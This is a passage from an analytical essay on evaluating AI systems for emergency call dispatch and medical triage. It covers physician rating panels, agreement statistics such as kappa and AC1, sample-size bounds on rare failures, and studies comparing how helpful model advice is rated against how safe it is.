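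Omissions are easy to overlook in a transcript because readers react mainly to what is there. A physician may be pleased with calm, sensible advice to a worried wife and not notice that the dispatcher never asked whether her husband was breathing normally. If the panel has listed that question as essential, omitting it counts as an error, however good the rest of the call sounds.

Error counts can also show when in a conversation a system goes wrong. Ge and colleagues had language models name the diagnosis as a conversation unfolded. A small model, Qwen3-4B, got its first diagnosis right 38% of the time, with an average confidence of 89%. By the end of the conversation, it was right 60% of the time. They could measure these early errors, which resemble the premature misclassification in DispatchMAS, because every conversation had a known diagnosis.

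HealthBench falls between the two approaches. Its criteria are set before the model answers, but its score adds up points, so an answer can make up for a dangerous statement by being thorough and polite. Averaging over thousands of conversations hides such errors further. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower, and that models were unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing context. That survey covers models from 2025, and OpenAI has since reported improvement on both weaknesses. A dispatch centre still can't determine from HealthBench's aggregate scores how many emergencies a model would miss.

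The weak point of error counting is the answer key, because the clinicians who write it disagree with one another. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing information contributed more to this disagreement than differences in physicians' strictness, which mattered little. Physicians split in 28.0% of cases where a HealthBench conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty and 13.4% where the information was complete but the medicine itself was uncertain.

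Given this result, adding the missing details to a vignette should bring the panel closer together. But real callers leave out details, misjudge breathing and change their story. The panel can give a firm answer on a fully detailed vignette, but no dispatcher faces that situation, and a vignette that resembles a real call may leave the panel divided. One solution is to have the panel judge the next step instead of the diagnosis. Physicians who can't agree on whether a man has fainted may still agree that the dispatcher must ask about his breathing now.

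Expert answer keys are also hard to produce at scale. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes replacing NOHARM's physicians with a jury of language models because physicians can't annotate enough answers. It also cites an earlier study by Draelos and colleagues, in which four older models gave unsafe answers to between 5% and 13% of 222 patient questions. An AI jury could check far more answers than that study covered. But if its members share a blind spot with the model being evaluated, they will miss the same mistakes, so clinicians would still have to check a sample of the jury's ratings.

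### Effects on live calls

The strictest position starts from the fact that a dispatch tool can help a patient only through other people. It can't help if the dispatcher ignores its alert about a cardiac arrest, or if the caller is too frightened to follow a perfect instruction. Physicians' ratings and error counts on written cases both leave out the dispatcher and the caller.

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized trial of a machine learning model, though not a language model, that listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen and warned dispatchers of suspected cardiac arrests. The researchers had good reason to be optimistic, because the model had detected a larger share of arrests than dispatchers had in an earlier study. They still ran the trial because almost no AI-based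 decision support tools had yet improved care in practice, and because models often do worse on real-world data than on the data used to develop them.

The model analysed calls in both arms of the trial, but dispatchers saw its alerts in only one, so the comparison isolated the effect of showing the alerts. Dispatchers who saw them did not recognise significantly more arrests. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that high sensitivity (the ability to detect most true arrests) "was not sufficient to improve recognition". Dispatchers would also need confidence in the model, and a panel reading the model's output could not have discovered that they lacked it.

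Spangler and colleagues in Uppsala add that the choice of standard can bias a comparison between a tool and dispatchers. Their tool, which was not a language model either, ranked patients waiting for an ambulance when too few were available. They had trained it to predict outcomes such as hospital admission, but dispatch nurses may have a different idea of who needs an ambulance most. Scoring both on hospital admission would have favoured the tool, while scoring both on the nurses' own judgment would have favoured the nurses. Spangler and colleagues therefore used the patients' vital signs, which ambulance crews usually measured on arrival, because neither the tool nor the nurses had any influence over that standard.

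They connect this choice to the orthogonality thesis, the idea from AI safety that a system's abilities are independent of its goals. A tool can predict hospital admission very well even if admission is a poor guide to who needs an ambulance first. Ratings raise the same concern. In DispatchMAS, the physicians' opinions were the only standard of good advice, so the study could not have revealed whether the physicians tended to reward the wrong things.

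Trials on live calls raise an ethical objection, which the Uppsala team addressed by limiting the risk to patients. The team let dispatchers overrule the tool and included only patients whom a nurse had already judged to need a low-priority ambulance, so the trial provides no evidence about the most urgent calls.

Even these trials don't meet a strict demand for patient outcomes. The main outcome in Copenhagen was whether dispatchers recognised the arrest, and in Uppsala it was whether the first available ambulance went to the patient with the worst vital signs. Both are much closer to patient outcomes than a helpfulness rating is, but neither is survival. Anyone who accepts these trials as evidence of benefit or safety is assuming, as Li and colleagues do, that the measurement is linked to patient outcomes. Unlike Li and colleagues, though, the trial teams measured something that happened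 to real people.

The Copenhagen result may also apply less to an LLM agent that handles the whole call, because it has no dispatcher to persuade, though it must still persuade the caller. Even with a human dispatcher, callers in the Scottish recordings took time to start compressions. A caller who distrusts a machine might take longer, or might hang up and ring again hoping to reach a person.

### Where the views divide

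A small sample can easily miss rare harm. Cardiac arrests made up about 0.7% of the calls that the Copenhagen model processed, so 100 randomly chosen calls would on average include fewer than one. Researchers can deliberately include more, as the DispatchMAS team did with life-critical events, but then each kind of emergency needs its own sample. Before OpenAI launched its product for clinicians, physicians tested 6,924 conversations and rated 99.6% of the answers safe and accurate, The Decoder reports. If the same failure rate applied to Copenhagen's roughly 130,000 emergency calls a year, about 520 would go wrong. The number of patients harmed would depend on the type of mistake, which can't be determined from the percentage.

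Agreement between raters does not solve this problem, since physicians can agree perfectly about the calls they have read and know nothing about the rest. High agreement can also be weak evidence that raters are reliable. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, physicians reviewed scoring criteria that a colleague had already vetted. They agreed on 93.7% of them, but Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, was close to zero because they had approved almost everything. The developers took the high agreement as a sign that the criteria were good, but not as proof that the reviewers were reliable.

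The views also differ on whether helpful advice is safe. OpenAI's panel found GPT-5.5 Instant both more helpful than physicians and less likely to miss red flags, which gives some support to the idea that helpfulness and safety go together. The omissions recorded in NOHARM suggest otherwise, since advice can be useful in every sentence and still lack the instruction that would have kept the patient alive. A test could settle the question for dispatch by having one group of physicians rate how helpful the advice was in a set of calls and another group use an answer key to count the dangerous errors in the same calls.

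It is harder to test whether a consensus is correct. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying the wording of scoring criteria made AI judges agree with one another more often but brought them no closer to the scores that humans gave. Physicians who practise together before rating, as the DispatchMAS panel did, might also learn to share a habit without becoming more accurate. Individual judgment can be inconsistent too. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists who looked again at a breast biopsy with atypia, a borderline finding, repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. Cardiac arrest is an exception because ambulance crews and registries can confirm it, so researchers can use a record of what the crew found instead of a consensus about what was wrong with the patient.

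The last dispute is whether results on text carry over to real calls. The Uppsala trial is somewhat encouraging, since the tool affected live decisions about as much as Spangler and colleagues had predicted from past data. In the Copenhagen trial, the model was as accurate on live calls as it had been in the earlier study, but its accuracy did not change what dispatchers did. Callers in both trials spoke to human staff throughout, so neither result shows whether a frightened caller would start chest compressions on a machine's instructions. Ge and colleagues found that training on synthetic conversations helped small language models diagnose patients in 60 conversations. They call these 60 conversations real-world, but their comparison of datasets lists the sources as role-play.

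## What agreement among four raters and 100 calls can prove

Li and colleagues cite the agreement among their four physicians as a reason to trust the DispatchMAS ratings. On the 20 calls that all four scored, Gwet's AC1 was above 0.70 for every item, which they call "substantial agreement". But two physicians who tick "yes" on nearly every call will agree most of the time, even if they read carelessly. Even perfect ratings of 100 calls reveal little about a kind of harm that happens once in a thousand calls.

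### Kappa and AC1

Researchers usually correct for lucky agreement by subtracting the amount they would expect from chance. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both take this form:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The result is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts. The two statistics differ in how they calculate chance agreement. For kappa, it is the product of the two raters' shares of "safe" answers plus the product of their shares of "unsafe" answers. For AC1 with two possible answers, it is 2p(1 − p), where p is the mean of the raters' shares of "safe" answers.

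Suppose two physicians read the same 100 calls and mark each one safe or unsafe:

| | Physician B: safe | Physician B: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician A: safe** | 90 | 5 |
| **Physician A: unsafe** | 5 | 0 |

The two physicians agree on 90 of the 100 calls, so raw agreement is 0.90. Each marks 95 calls safe and 5 unsafe. For kappa, chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, slightly above the raw agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, which is no better than guessing. For AC1, chance agreement is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or about 0.89, which indicates very good agreement.

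Defenders of AC1 regard the kappa result as an artefact, because kappa can fall sharply when one answer dominates, even if the raters almost always agree. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) makes this case with three evaluators' judgments of 57 randomized trials. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, four pairs of psychiatric raters agreed on 88–100% of diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder, yet one pair had a kappa of only 0.565, against an AC1 of 0.757. Gwet objects that kappa's chance agreement can rise to 1, when it should never exceed 0.5. If nearly every call is plainly fine, two physicians who both rate one as fine are probably not guessing.

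Li and colleagues had good reason to choose AC1 for a questionnaire on which most answers were favourable, but the kappa of −0.05 is still a useful warning. The two physicians each marked five of the 100 calls "unsafe" and never marked the same one. If they had placed their marks at random, they would have overlapped on 0.25 calls on average. Their ratings therefore give no evidence that either physician can recognise an unsafe call. AC1 is high because neither physician marked 90 of the calls unsafe, but patient safety depends on the ten calls that only one of them marked.

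DispatchMAS may have had the same problem. Four physicians scoring 20 calls give 80 answers to each yes/no item. If nine or fewer of those answers are "no", AC1 stays above 0.70 even if no two physicians say "no" to the same call. Over all 100 calls, the dispatcher gave advice in 91%, contacted the correct services in 94% and told the caller to ring back in 97%. If the rates were similar in the 20 shared calls, all three items would have passed 0.70 even if the physicians had never agreed on which calls failed.

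If the disagreement over services came from one physician answering "no" on 5 of the 20 shared calls, AC1 for that item would be 0.86, but Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, would be about −0.07. This pattern is consistent with the reported threshold.

AC1 can also overstate agreement on the five-point questions, because unused answers lower its allowance for chance. The general formula, given in *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, calculates that allowance by summing each answer's share multiplied by one minus that share, then dividing by the number of possible answers minus one. If two physicians tossed a coin between 4 and 5 on every call, they would agree half the time by chance. Kappa would be 0, but AC1 would be 0.43 because the scale also includes 1, 2 and 3. AC1 also penalizes a 4 against a 5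 as heavily as a 1 against a 5. Gwet's AC2 gives partial credit for near misses, so it would have suited the eight five-point items better.

The word "substantial" is also a poor fit. It comes from a scale that Landis and Koch proposed for kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying that scale to AC1 because values of the two statistics are not comparable. *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition*, a study of marks in children's shed teeth, reports both statistics and notes that AC1 is generally higher and has no agreed thresholds of its own. Li and colleagues could also report both. They could add a simple count of how many calls at least one physician marked as a failure, and how many of those a second physician also marked.

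The team also compared the physicians' scores item by item. The physicians differed significantly on two items, and the team reads the lack of a difference on the others as "a high degree of consensus". But these tests compare how generous the physicians were overall. In the example of 100 calls, the two physicians each marked five calls unsafe but never chose the same call, and such a test would find no difference between them.

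No agreement statistic shows whether the raters are right. If both physicians pass a call in which the dispatcher mistook a cardiac arrest for a faint, their agreement goes up. If they pass all 100 calls, AC1 is 1 (kappa can't be calculated, because its formula would divide by zero). They would get the same AC1 whether all 100 calls were safe or they had missed every failure.

### What four raters add to one

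A second opinion makes a score more trustworthy, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the gain. It starts from reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the cases. The rest is noise, such as a rater's mood, strictness or misreading. When several raters score the same case and researchers average the scores, the real difference remains and the noise partly cancels out. If a single score has reliability r, its noise is 1 − r, and averaging k independent scores cuts the noise to (1 − r)/k. The reliability of the average is therefore:

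r / (r + (1 − r)/k), or equivalently kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If a single score has a reliability of 0.25, the average of four raters' scores has a reliability of 0.57, which is more than double but well short of four times as high. Eight raters would raise it to 0.73, and twelve to 0.80.

The gain applies only to calls that several raters scored, which in DispatchMAS were the 20 shared calls. Each of the other 80 calls had only one rater, so if that physician failed to notice that the dispatcher never asked about breathing, no one else could catch the mistake. The shared calls help the team estimate how far to trust a single physician's score, but they don't make the scores on the other 80 calls more reliable.

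Li and colleagues can reply that they were evaluating the system as a whole, and that a percentage over 100 calls is steadier than a verdict on any one of them, because random noise cancels out across calls as well as across raters. A rater's habits cancel out less. If the physicians divided the 80 calls evenly, one unusually lenient physician would have decided a quarter of those scores. An average of 4.5 can also include a few calls handled badly enough to kill someone, and a safety reviewer needs to know which calls those were.

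### How physicians judge preventable deaths

For decades, physicians have reviewed hospital deaths to judge whether better care would have saved the patient, and researchers have measured how well the reviewers agree. The best-known study is Hayward and Hofer's *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (2001). Thirteen practising physicians carried out 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals, scoring each death on a five-point scale from "definitely" to "definitely not" preventable. *Ranking Hospitals Based on Preventable Hospital Death Rates* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2019) lists the reliability of a single review in that study as 0.34, which means that about two-thirds of the variation in scores was noise.

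In *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, Manaseki-Holland, Lilford, Hofer and colleagues (2016) reanalysed the same 111 deaths and got an even less favourable result, estimating the reliability of a single review at 0.23. They also analysed 191 deaths in England and Wales, which 22 hospital consultants had reviewed after a day and a half of training, and estimated the reliability there at 0.27. They calculated that if a single review has a reliability of about 0.25, a hospital would need to average 12 independent reviews of a death to reach 0.80, the standard they used for deciding whether an individual death was preventable.

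Other studies found similar results. The 2019 review covered 23 of them and found kappas of 0.10 to 0.50 for whether a death was preventable. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues estimated that at a kappa of 0.35, a high-stakes decision about one death would need 8 to 17 reviews. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same numbers for target reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.90.

In the British data, 58% of the variation in the five-point scores was left over as inconsistency from one review to the next, while only 14% came from some reviewers being stricter than others. Borgohain and Mariathas likewise found that strictness explained little of the disagreement between physicians in HealthBench. Practising together on a calibration set, as the DispatchMAS physicians did, may therefore leave most of the disagreement in place, since physicians can settle on a common standard and still react differently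 to a particular call.

A single reviewer can err in both directions. In the British study, reviewers judged the death probably or definitely preventable in 9% of individual reviews. After Manaseki-Holland and colleagues adjusted for the reviewers' inconsistency, less than 1% of deaths fell into those categories, so most colleagues would not have agreed with many of those judgments. Reviewers also often missed possibly preventable deaths in *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, where four physicians reviewed each death. A statistical model sorted the deaths into two groups, and any one reviewer had a 50% chance of giving one of the lowest ratings to a death in the "possibly preventable" group.

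The factual items in the DispatchMAS questionnaire are probably more reliable than the hospital figures suggest. Checking whether the dispatcher asked for an address is much easier than deciding whether a patient would have lived with better care, which means imagining a different course of events from a long hospital record. Even in hospital reviews, physicians agree better about what happened than about whether it could have been avoided. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, a hospital committee reviewed the same records twice and was consistent about whether the patient had suffered an adverse event, but only fairly consistent about whether it was preventable. A question such as "would this advice have harmed the patient?" also requires imagining what would have happened, so a panel might do little better on it than the hospital reviewers.

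The hospital figures also can't be compared directly with the DispatchMAS figure. Reliability, like kappa, drops when almost all the cases are alike, and most hospital deaths are not preventable. Equally good reviewers could therefore produce a reliability of 0.25 in one setting and an AC1 of 0.70 in the other.

### Mistakes that raters share

The Spearman-Brown formula works only if the raters' errors are independent. If all the raters err in the same direction, adding more makes the average more stable but not more accurate. In *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?*, Leape (2001), who had worked on an earlier and much larger study of medical errors, accused Hayward and Hofer's reviewers of this kind of shared bias. He argued that after headlines about up to 98,000 deaths a year from errors, many physicians wanted to show that things were not so bad, perhaps without realising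 it. He also objected that the sample was small and unrepresentative, and that only 62 of the 111 deaths had more than one review.

Leape had a stake in the dispute, because the 98,000 figure came from his study, and he offered no evidence about what these thirteen reviewers believed. He also pointed out that they judged 6% of the deaths probably preventable, close to the 8% in his study, which would be strange if bias had badly distorted their judgment. Still, he was right on the general point that thirteen physicians with the same motive can agree closely and all be wrong.

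A better-documented bias works in the opposite direction: physicians judge care more harshly when they know that the patient did badly. The DispatchMAS physicians were free of this hindsight bias because the simulated patients had no outcomes. But knowing that a patient died also gives a reviewer a reason to go back over the call and look for where it went wrong. A physician reading a polite transcript with no outcome has less reason to do so. This matters because the hospital committee found more adverse events when it read the same records again.

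If each rater notices half of all dangerous errors, and each rater's misses are independent of the others', two raters together notice 75% and four notice 94%. If they all overlook the same half, four raters notice 50%, the same as one. The second panel would score higher on agreement statistics because its members give the same answers. A panel of people with different training might score lower on AC1 but protect patients better.

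### Who should be on the panel

Four raters and 100 calls is not a small study by the standards of the field. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 142 studies in which people judged the output of language models. Most used 20 or fewer raters and 100 or fewer outputs. For clinical decision support, the closest category to dispatch, the medians were two raters and 22 outputs. That was the lowest median number of raters for any use, even though the risks are high. The reviewers suspect this is because qualified clinicians are hard to find and expensive. Studies with more raters tended to have fewer outputs.

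Only 29% of the studies stated that their raters were blinded, and 56% did not report whether they were. DispatchMAS did better than many of them because it used blinded raters and a practice round. Its weaknesses are therefore more informative, since they come from the usual method and not from carelessness.

Tam and colleagues turned their findings into a framework called QUEST. It asks raters to judge how good the information is, how well the model understands and reasons, how it expresses itself, whether its answer is biased or harmful, and how far they trust it. Later studies have adopted it, but most still use small panels. In *Four general‐purpose large language models*, three knee surgeons each scored 80 answers. *Promising performance of locally deployed large language models*, which tested answers to patients' questions after orthopaedic surgery, had four reviewers. *Expert Evaluation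 and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* is an exception, with 31 clinicians who each judged 30 summaries. Having every clinician read every summary shows how opinions vary, but 30 summaries are too few to reveal a rare mistake. To find rare mistakes, it might be better to have three clinicians read each of 310 summaries, which would take the same 930 readings.

Tam and colleagues also hold that raters should resemble the people who will use the system. This is awkward to apply to an emergency line, where the users are frightened members of the public if the system is fully automated, and working dispatchers if it is a decision support tool. The DispatchMAS panel included no one from either group.

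Physicians are still the natural choice for some questions. They know which combinations of symptoms are dangerous, and they are well placed to notice that a "faint" with snoring breaths might be a cardiac arrest. But they normally see patients in person, with time to take a history, and may approve of thorough questioning that a dispatcher would find far too slow. Dispatchers have heard hundreds of callers misunderstand "is he breathing normally?" and can judge whether a particular caller would have understood it. Paramedics see what the call leads to, including when they arrive with the wrong equipment or find a locked door that nobody mentioned.

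Mixed panels, which Li and colleagues also favour, are practical. In *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, orthopaedic surgeons, sports physicians, physiotherapists and radiologists judged advice on bone stress injuries together. For dispatch, though, averaging the professions into one score would be a mistake. If three physicians rate the number of questions 4 and a dispatcher rates it 2 because the ambulance should already have left, the average of 3.5 hides the dispatcher's objection, which is the most useful comment on the call. A better design would give each profession the questions it knows best and have the others look again whenever one raises a serious objection.

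### What a clean run of calls can rule out

Even if a perfect panel found nothing wrong in 100 calls, the system could be dangerous, because a rare failure may not turn up in so small a sample. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a claim of no serious harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, and at how many patients. Readers can calculate the chance that a sample of a given size would miss a failure of a given frequency.

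Let p be the chance that a call ends in a dangerous failure, and assume that the calls are independent. The chance that a single call is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n calls in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean run has a 5% chance of occurring when (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3, and p is about 3/n.

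This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that did not appear in trials, including within subgroups such as older patients.

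If a system handles 100 calls without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3% at 95% confidence. A system with a higher failure rate would be unlikely to produce that result, but one that fails in 1% or 2% of calls could easily do so. The 95% level is a convention, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that lets researchers choose a stricter one. At 99% confidence, the bound rises to 4.5%.

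The DispatchMAS calls were not fully independent, since each of the 50 patients appeared in two of them with different callers. An agent that handles a patient's illness correctly when a relative calls will probably also do so when a bystander calls. In the worst case, the second call adds no information, so the effective sample size is 50 and the bound is 5.8%. About 16 of the dialogues, based on 8 patients, involved life-critical events. The 3/n shortcut is too rough for such small numbers, so the table uses the exact formula, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

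| Sample with no failures found | Upper bound if raters notice every failure | Upper bound if raters notice half |
|---|---|---|
| 8 independent life-critical cases | 31% | 62% |
| 16 independent life-critical dialogues | 17% | 34% |
| 50 independent patients | 5.8% | 12% |
| 100 independent calls | 3% | 6% |
| 3,000 independent calls | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The table illustrates the most that a study of this size could have established if everything had gone perfectly. DispatchMAS did not count harms, and it described calls in which the agent had failed.

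The right-hand column allows for raters who miss failures. If they notice only a random half of the failures, the rate of *noticed* failures is p/2, so the bound on p doubles. One half is only an example, but the hospital reviews suggest it is not wildly pessimistic. Doubling also assumes that the raters could have noticed any of the failures. If none of them can recognize a certain kind of mistake, a clean run puts no limit on the rate of that mistake, however many calls they read.

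The uncertainty is greater for individual complaints. DispatchMAS covered 32 complaints with about three calls each, and even if all three are handled correctly, the upper bound on the failure rate is 63%. A dispatcher that mishandled half of stroke calls would have a one in eight chance of handling three correctly.

Where raters did find problems, the percentages are less precise than they look. The agent contacted the correct services in 94% of cases. If that means it erred in 6 of 100 independent calls, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate is about 2% to 13%. Treating the calls as 50 pairs, or accounting for the physicians' disagreement on this item, would widen the interval.

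Copenhagen's emergency line takes roughly 130,000 calls a year, so a 3% bound would still allow up to 3,900 dangerous failures. A centre might reasonably want proof that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, which would allow up to 130. That would take about 3,000 calls with no failures found, or 6,000 if raters notice only half of the failures. If raters found one failure among the 3,000, the centre would need about 4,700 calls in total with no second failure. With one reader per call, four physicians would each have to read 750 transcripts to cover 3,000 calls, compared with about 40 each in DispatchMAS. The calls would also have to resemble those the centre receives, which nobody can guarantee for AI-generated calls.

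### Testing with hard cases

Developers can reasonably reply that there is no need to test an agent on 3,000 ordinary calls when a few well-chosen ones would expose its faults. If an agent makes a fatal mistake in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary calls, a sample of 100 has less than a 10% chance of including one. Suppose the mistake happens when a caller describes gasping as breathing, and the agent gets 1 in 10 of those calls wrong. Then 29 such calls are enough for a 95% chance of catching it. This also makes better use of the physicians' time, because every transcript they read contains a situation chosen to expose mistakes.

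Simulation suits this approach because researchers can generate as many difficult callers as they like. Li and colleagues present their platform partly as a way to stress-test protocols, and their experiments with resistant, vague and poorly informed callers were a start. A panel of experienced dispatchers could suggest much harder cases from memory. Two raters could then read every transcript, and the team could publish each failure with the words that caused it. A developer can fix a fault after seeing it once, without knowing how common it is.

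Results from calls designed to trip up an agent don't estimate its failure rate in real use. An agent that fails in 10% of these calls might fail in 1% of real calls or in 1 of 10,000, depending on how often such calls come in. If gasping patients described as breathing account for 1% of a centre's calls, a 10% failure rate on them adds one failure per 1,000 calls, and if they account for 5%, it adds five. The researchers would need to count these calls in real recordings, and would still have to estimate the failures in all the other calls. Passing every hard case doesn't establish a real-world failure rate either, since the agent may still fail on hard cases its testers didn't think of.

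Hayward and Hofer faced a version of this problem. They deliberately included extra deaths of patients with abnormal laboratory results, in whom errors were more likely. They could still estimate a rate for all deaths because they had drawn the sample from a much larger set of hospital records, which showed how much rarer such patients were in ordinary practice and let them weight each death accordingly. Li and colleagues picked their 50 patients by hand from people who had already reached critical care, so they have no such weights, and their percentages describe only the calls they made.

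## Whether advice rated helpful is also safe

A larger panel makes a helpfulness rating more reliable but doesn't show what the raters were responding to. A physician who gives a dispatcher's advice 4 out of 5 may be judging its medical correctness, completeness, kindness, readability, or resemblance to what the physician would have said, and usually the score is some mixture of these. Wrong or missing advice can injure the patient directly, while a brusque tone can do so only through its effect on the caller.

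Tone and content don't always improve together. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Kaur and colleagues in which 49 healthcare professionals judged ten replies to patients by GPT-3.5, an old model, and ten by doctors. The AI's replies scored significantly higher for empathy and readability, but not for accuracy or relevance. A single helpfulness score would have made the AI's replies look better overall because of their tone.

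A fluent reply can also contain little that a physician would keep. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers there analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians, and compared AI-written replies with real ones. They concluded that physicians may spend longer editing the AI's drafts than writing their own.

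A rater's expectations are hard to remove. Graversen, Christensen and colleagues (2020), in *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, had physicians rate recorded calls after masking clues to who had answered them. The raters still tended to favour calls handled by people with their own professional background. Physicians might likewise favour an AI that takes a history the way a hospital physician does.

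### A courteous call that costs two minutes

Suppose the wife of the collapsed man reaches a dispatcher who confirms the address in 36 seconds, the Scottish median, and calmly explains that a few questions will help to send the right crew. She says her husband has fainted. The dispatcher asks how old he is, whether he has fainted before, whether he hit his head, what medicines he takes, and whether he has diabetes or a heart condition. These are sensible questions about a faint, and each takes about 20 seconds to ask and answer. The dispatcher asks about his breathing only after these questions, and she then mentions the snoring noise. A little over three minutes into the call, the dispatcher recognises a cardiac arrest, praises her for staying calm, and gives flawless instructions for chest compressions.

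A physician reading the transcript of this call at a desk could be "very satisfied" on every item of the DispatchMAS questionnaire. The dispatcher obtained the location, explained the need for questions, acknowledged the caller's distress and sent the right service. By the end, the dispatcher and caller agreed on what was wrong, and the advice was correct, complete and kind. Every question was relevant to the problem as the caller described it, so the physician would have no particular reason to object to the six extra ones.

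If the dispatcher had asked about breathing first, they would have recognized the cardiac arrest in little more than a minute, within the American Heart Association's 90-second benchmark. The six questions delayed compressions by two minutes. Survival falls by 7–10% for each minute without intervention, so the delay lowers the man's chance of survival by roughly 14–20%. The harm came from the order of the questions, which none of the satisfaction items covers.

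### Scoring quality and danger separately

Researchers can check whether better-rated advice is also safer by having raters score the same answers for quality and safety. Cai, Bi and colleagues did this in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (October 2026), which tested six models that were publicly available that August. They wrote 50 cases, half of which needed an emergency department immediately, and submitted each case three times to each model. Two urologists rated the 900 answers from 1 to 5 on eight aspects of quality. They also gave each answer an error score from 0 to 3, where 2 meant a major error that could misdirect the patient's care and 3 meant a dangerous error that could cause delay, harm or unsafe self-treatment.

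| Model | Mean quality | Correct triage | Dangerous errors | Major or dangerous errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQ (a Chinese health assistant) | 4.15 | 88.7% | 3.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.96 | 91.3% | 2.0% | 12.0% |
| Qwen 3.8-MAX | 3.74 | 94.0% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| Kimi 3.0 | 3.72 | 88.7% | 4.0% | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.72 | 80.7% | 3.3% | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 3.68 | 91.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% |

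AQ's quality score was significantly higher than any other model's, yet it made five dangerous errors in 150 answers while Qwen made one. The better-rated models look somewhat safer if only dangerous errors count, with AQ as the main exception, but the two best-rated models have the worst records once major errors are included. None of the differences in error rates was statistically significant, so these figures don't prove that quality and safety are unrelated. They do suggest that 150 answers per model are far too few to rank models on danger, even when they can be enough to rank them on quality.

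The individual quality items reveal more than the average. Claude scored highest for putting the important information first and making it easy to act on (4.86), but it had the lowest triage accuracy. One case described a 58-year-old with diabetes, a low fever and a numb, swollen perineum, possible signs of a fast-spreading infection called Fournier's gangrene. Claude attributed the numbness partly to diabetic nerve damage and recommended a routine appointment "today or tomorrow". Both urologists thought this could falsely reassure the patient and delay surgery. AQ scored highest on most of the content items but lowest for organisation, and it used terms such as "percutaneous nephrostomy" that a patient deciding whether to go to hospital doesn't need.

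An answer that got the urgency right could still be unsafe. In a case where a tight foreskin had cut off circulation, Kimi and DeepSeek rightly sent the patient to the emergency department but also gave detailed instructions for fixing the problem by hand at home. Both raters judged these instructions unsafe because failed attempts could delay treatment.

Cai and colleagues warn that giving all eight quality items equal weight may hide critical safety errors. An answer that scores 1 on the precautions item and 5 on the other seven averages 4.5, which is higher than any model's mean score in the study.

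The urologists agreed closely on the severity of errors, with a weighted kappa of 0.92. They agreed far more than the hospital reviewers who judged whether deaths were preventable, probably because the urologists' cases were short and the right level of urgency had been settled beforehand. Physicians can evidently score danger consistently when the questionnaire includes it and the case is clear.

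A study of general emergency questions, *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients* (Gerhardinger, Straub and colleagues, 2026), used a much weaker questionnaire. Eight clinicians judged three older models' answers to 15 common questions, 45 answers in all. No item asked whether following an answer could hurt someone. The clinicians approved of the answers' clarity in 79% of ratings, their empathy in 72% and their completeness in 65%. Agreement between raters, measured by the intraclass correlation, was close to zero for completeness and below zero for clarity and empathy, the two qualities with the highest approval.

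The prompt told the models to be clear and empathetic, which probably raised their scores for clarity and empathy. The clinicians scored these qualities for all three answers to a question together, so the results don't show which model was clear and which was incomplete. More than two-thirds of the clinicians were still willing to use such tools in practice.

### Severe harm and popularity

The NOHARM benchmark measures the potential harm of advice, not its style. At least two specialists and a third physician rated each possible action in a case from 1 to 9. A 9 means that omitting the action could cause severe harm, a 1 means that taking it could cause severe harm, and middle ratings mean that it makes little difference either way. In the latest version of *First, do NOHARM*, the best system's advice carried a potential for severe harm in 2.9% of cases, compared with 24.6% for the worst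 system.

The first version, from December 2025, tested 31 models and included a comparison with other benchmarks. Omissions accounted for half of all harmful errors but 76.6% of the severe ones. Some of that pattern comes from the cases themselves, because omissions would account for 63.9% of severe errors if a program chose actions at random. The researchers also tested a hypothetical adviser who offered only reassurance, which contains no false medical statement and could be very pleasant to read. This adviser made 29 severe errors over the 100 cases, compared with 12 to 15 for the best models and about 40 for the worst.

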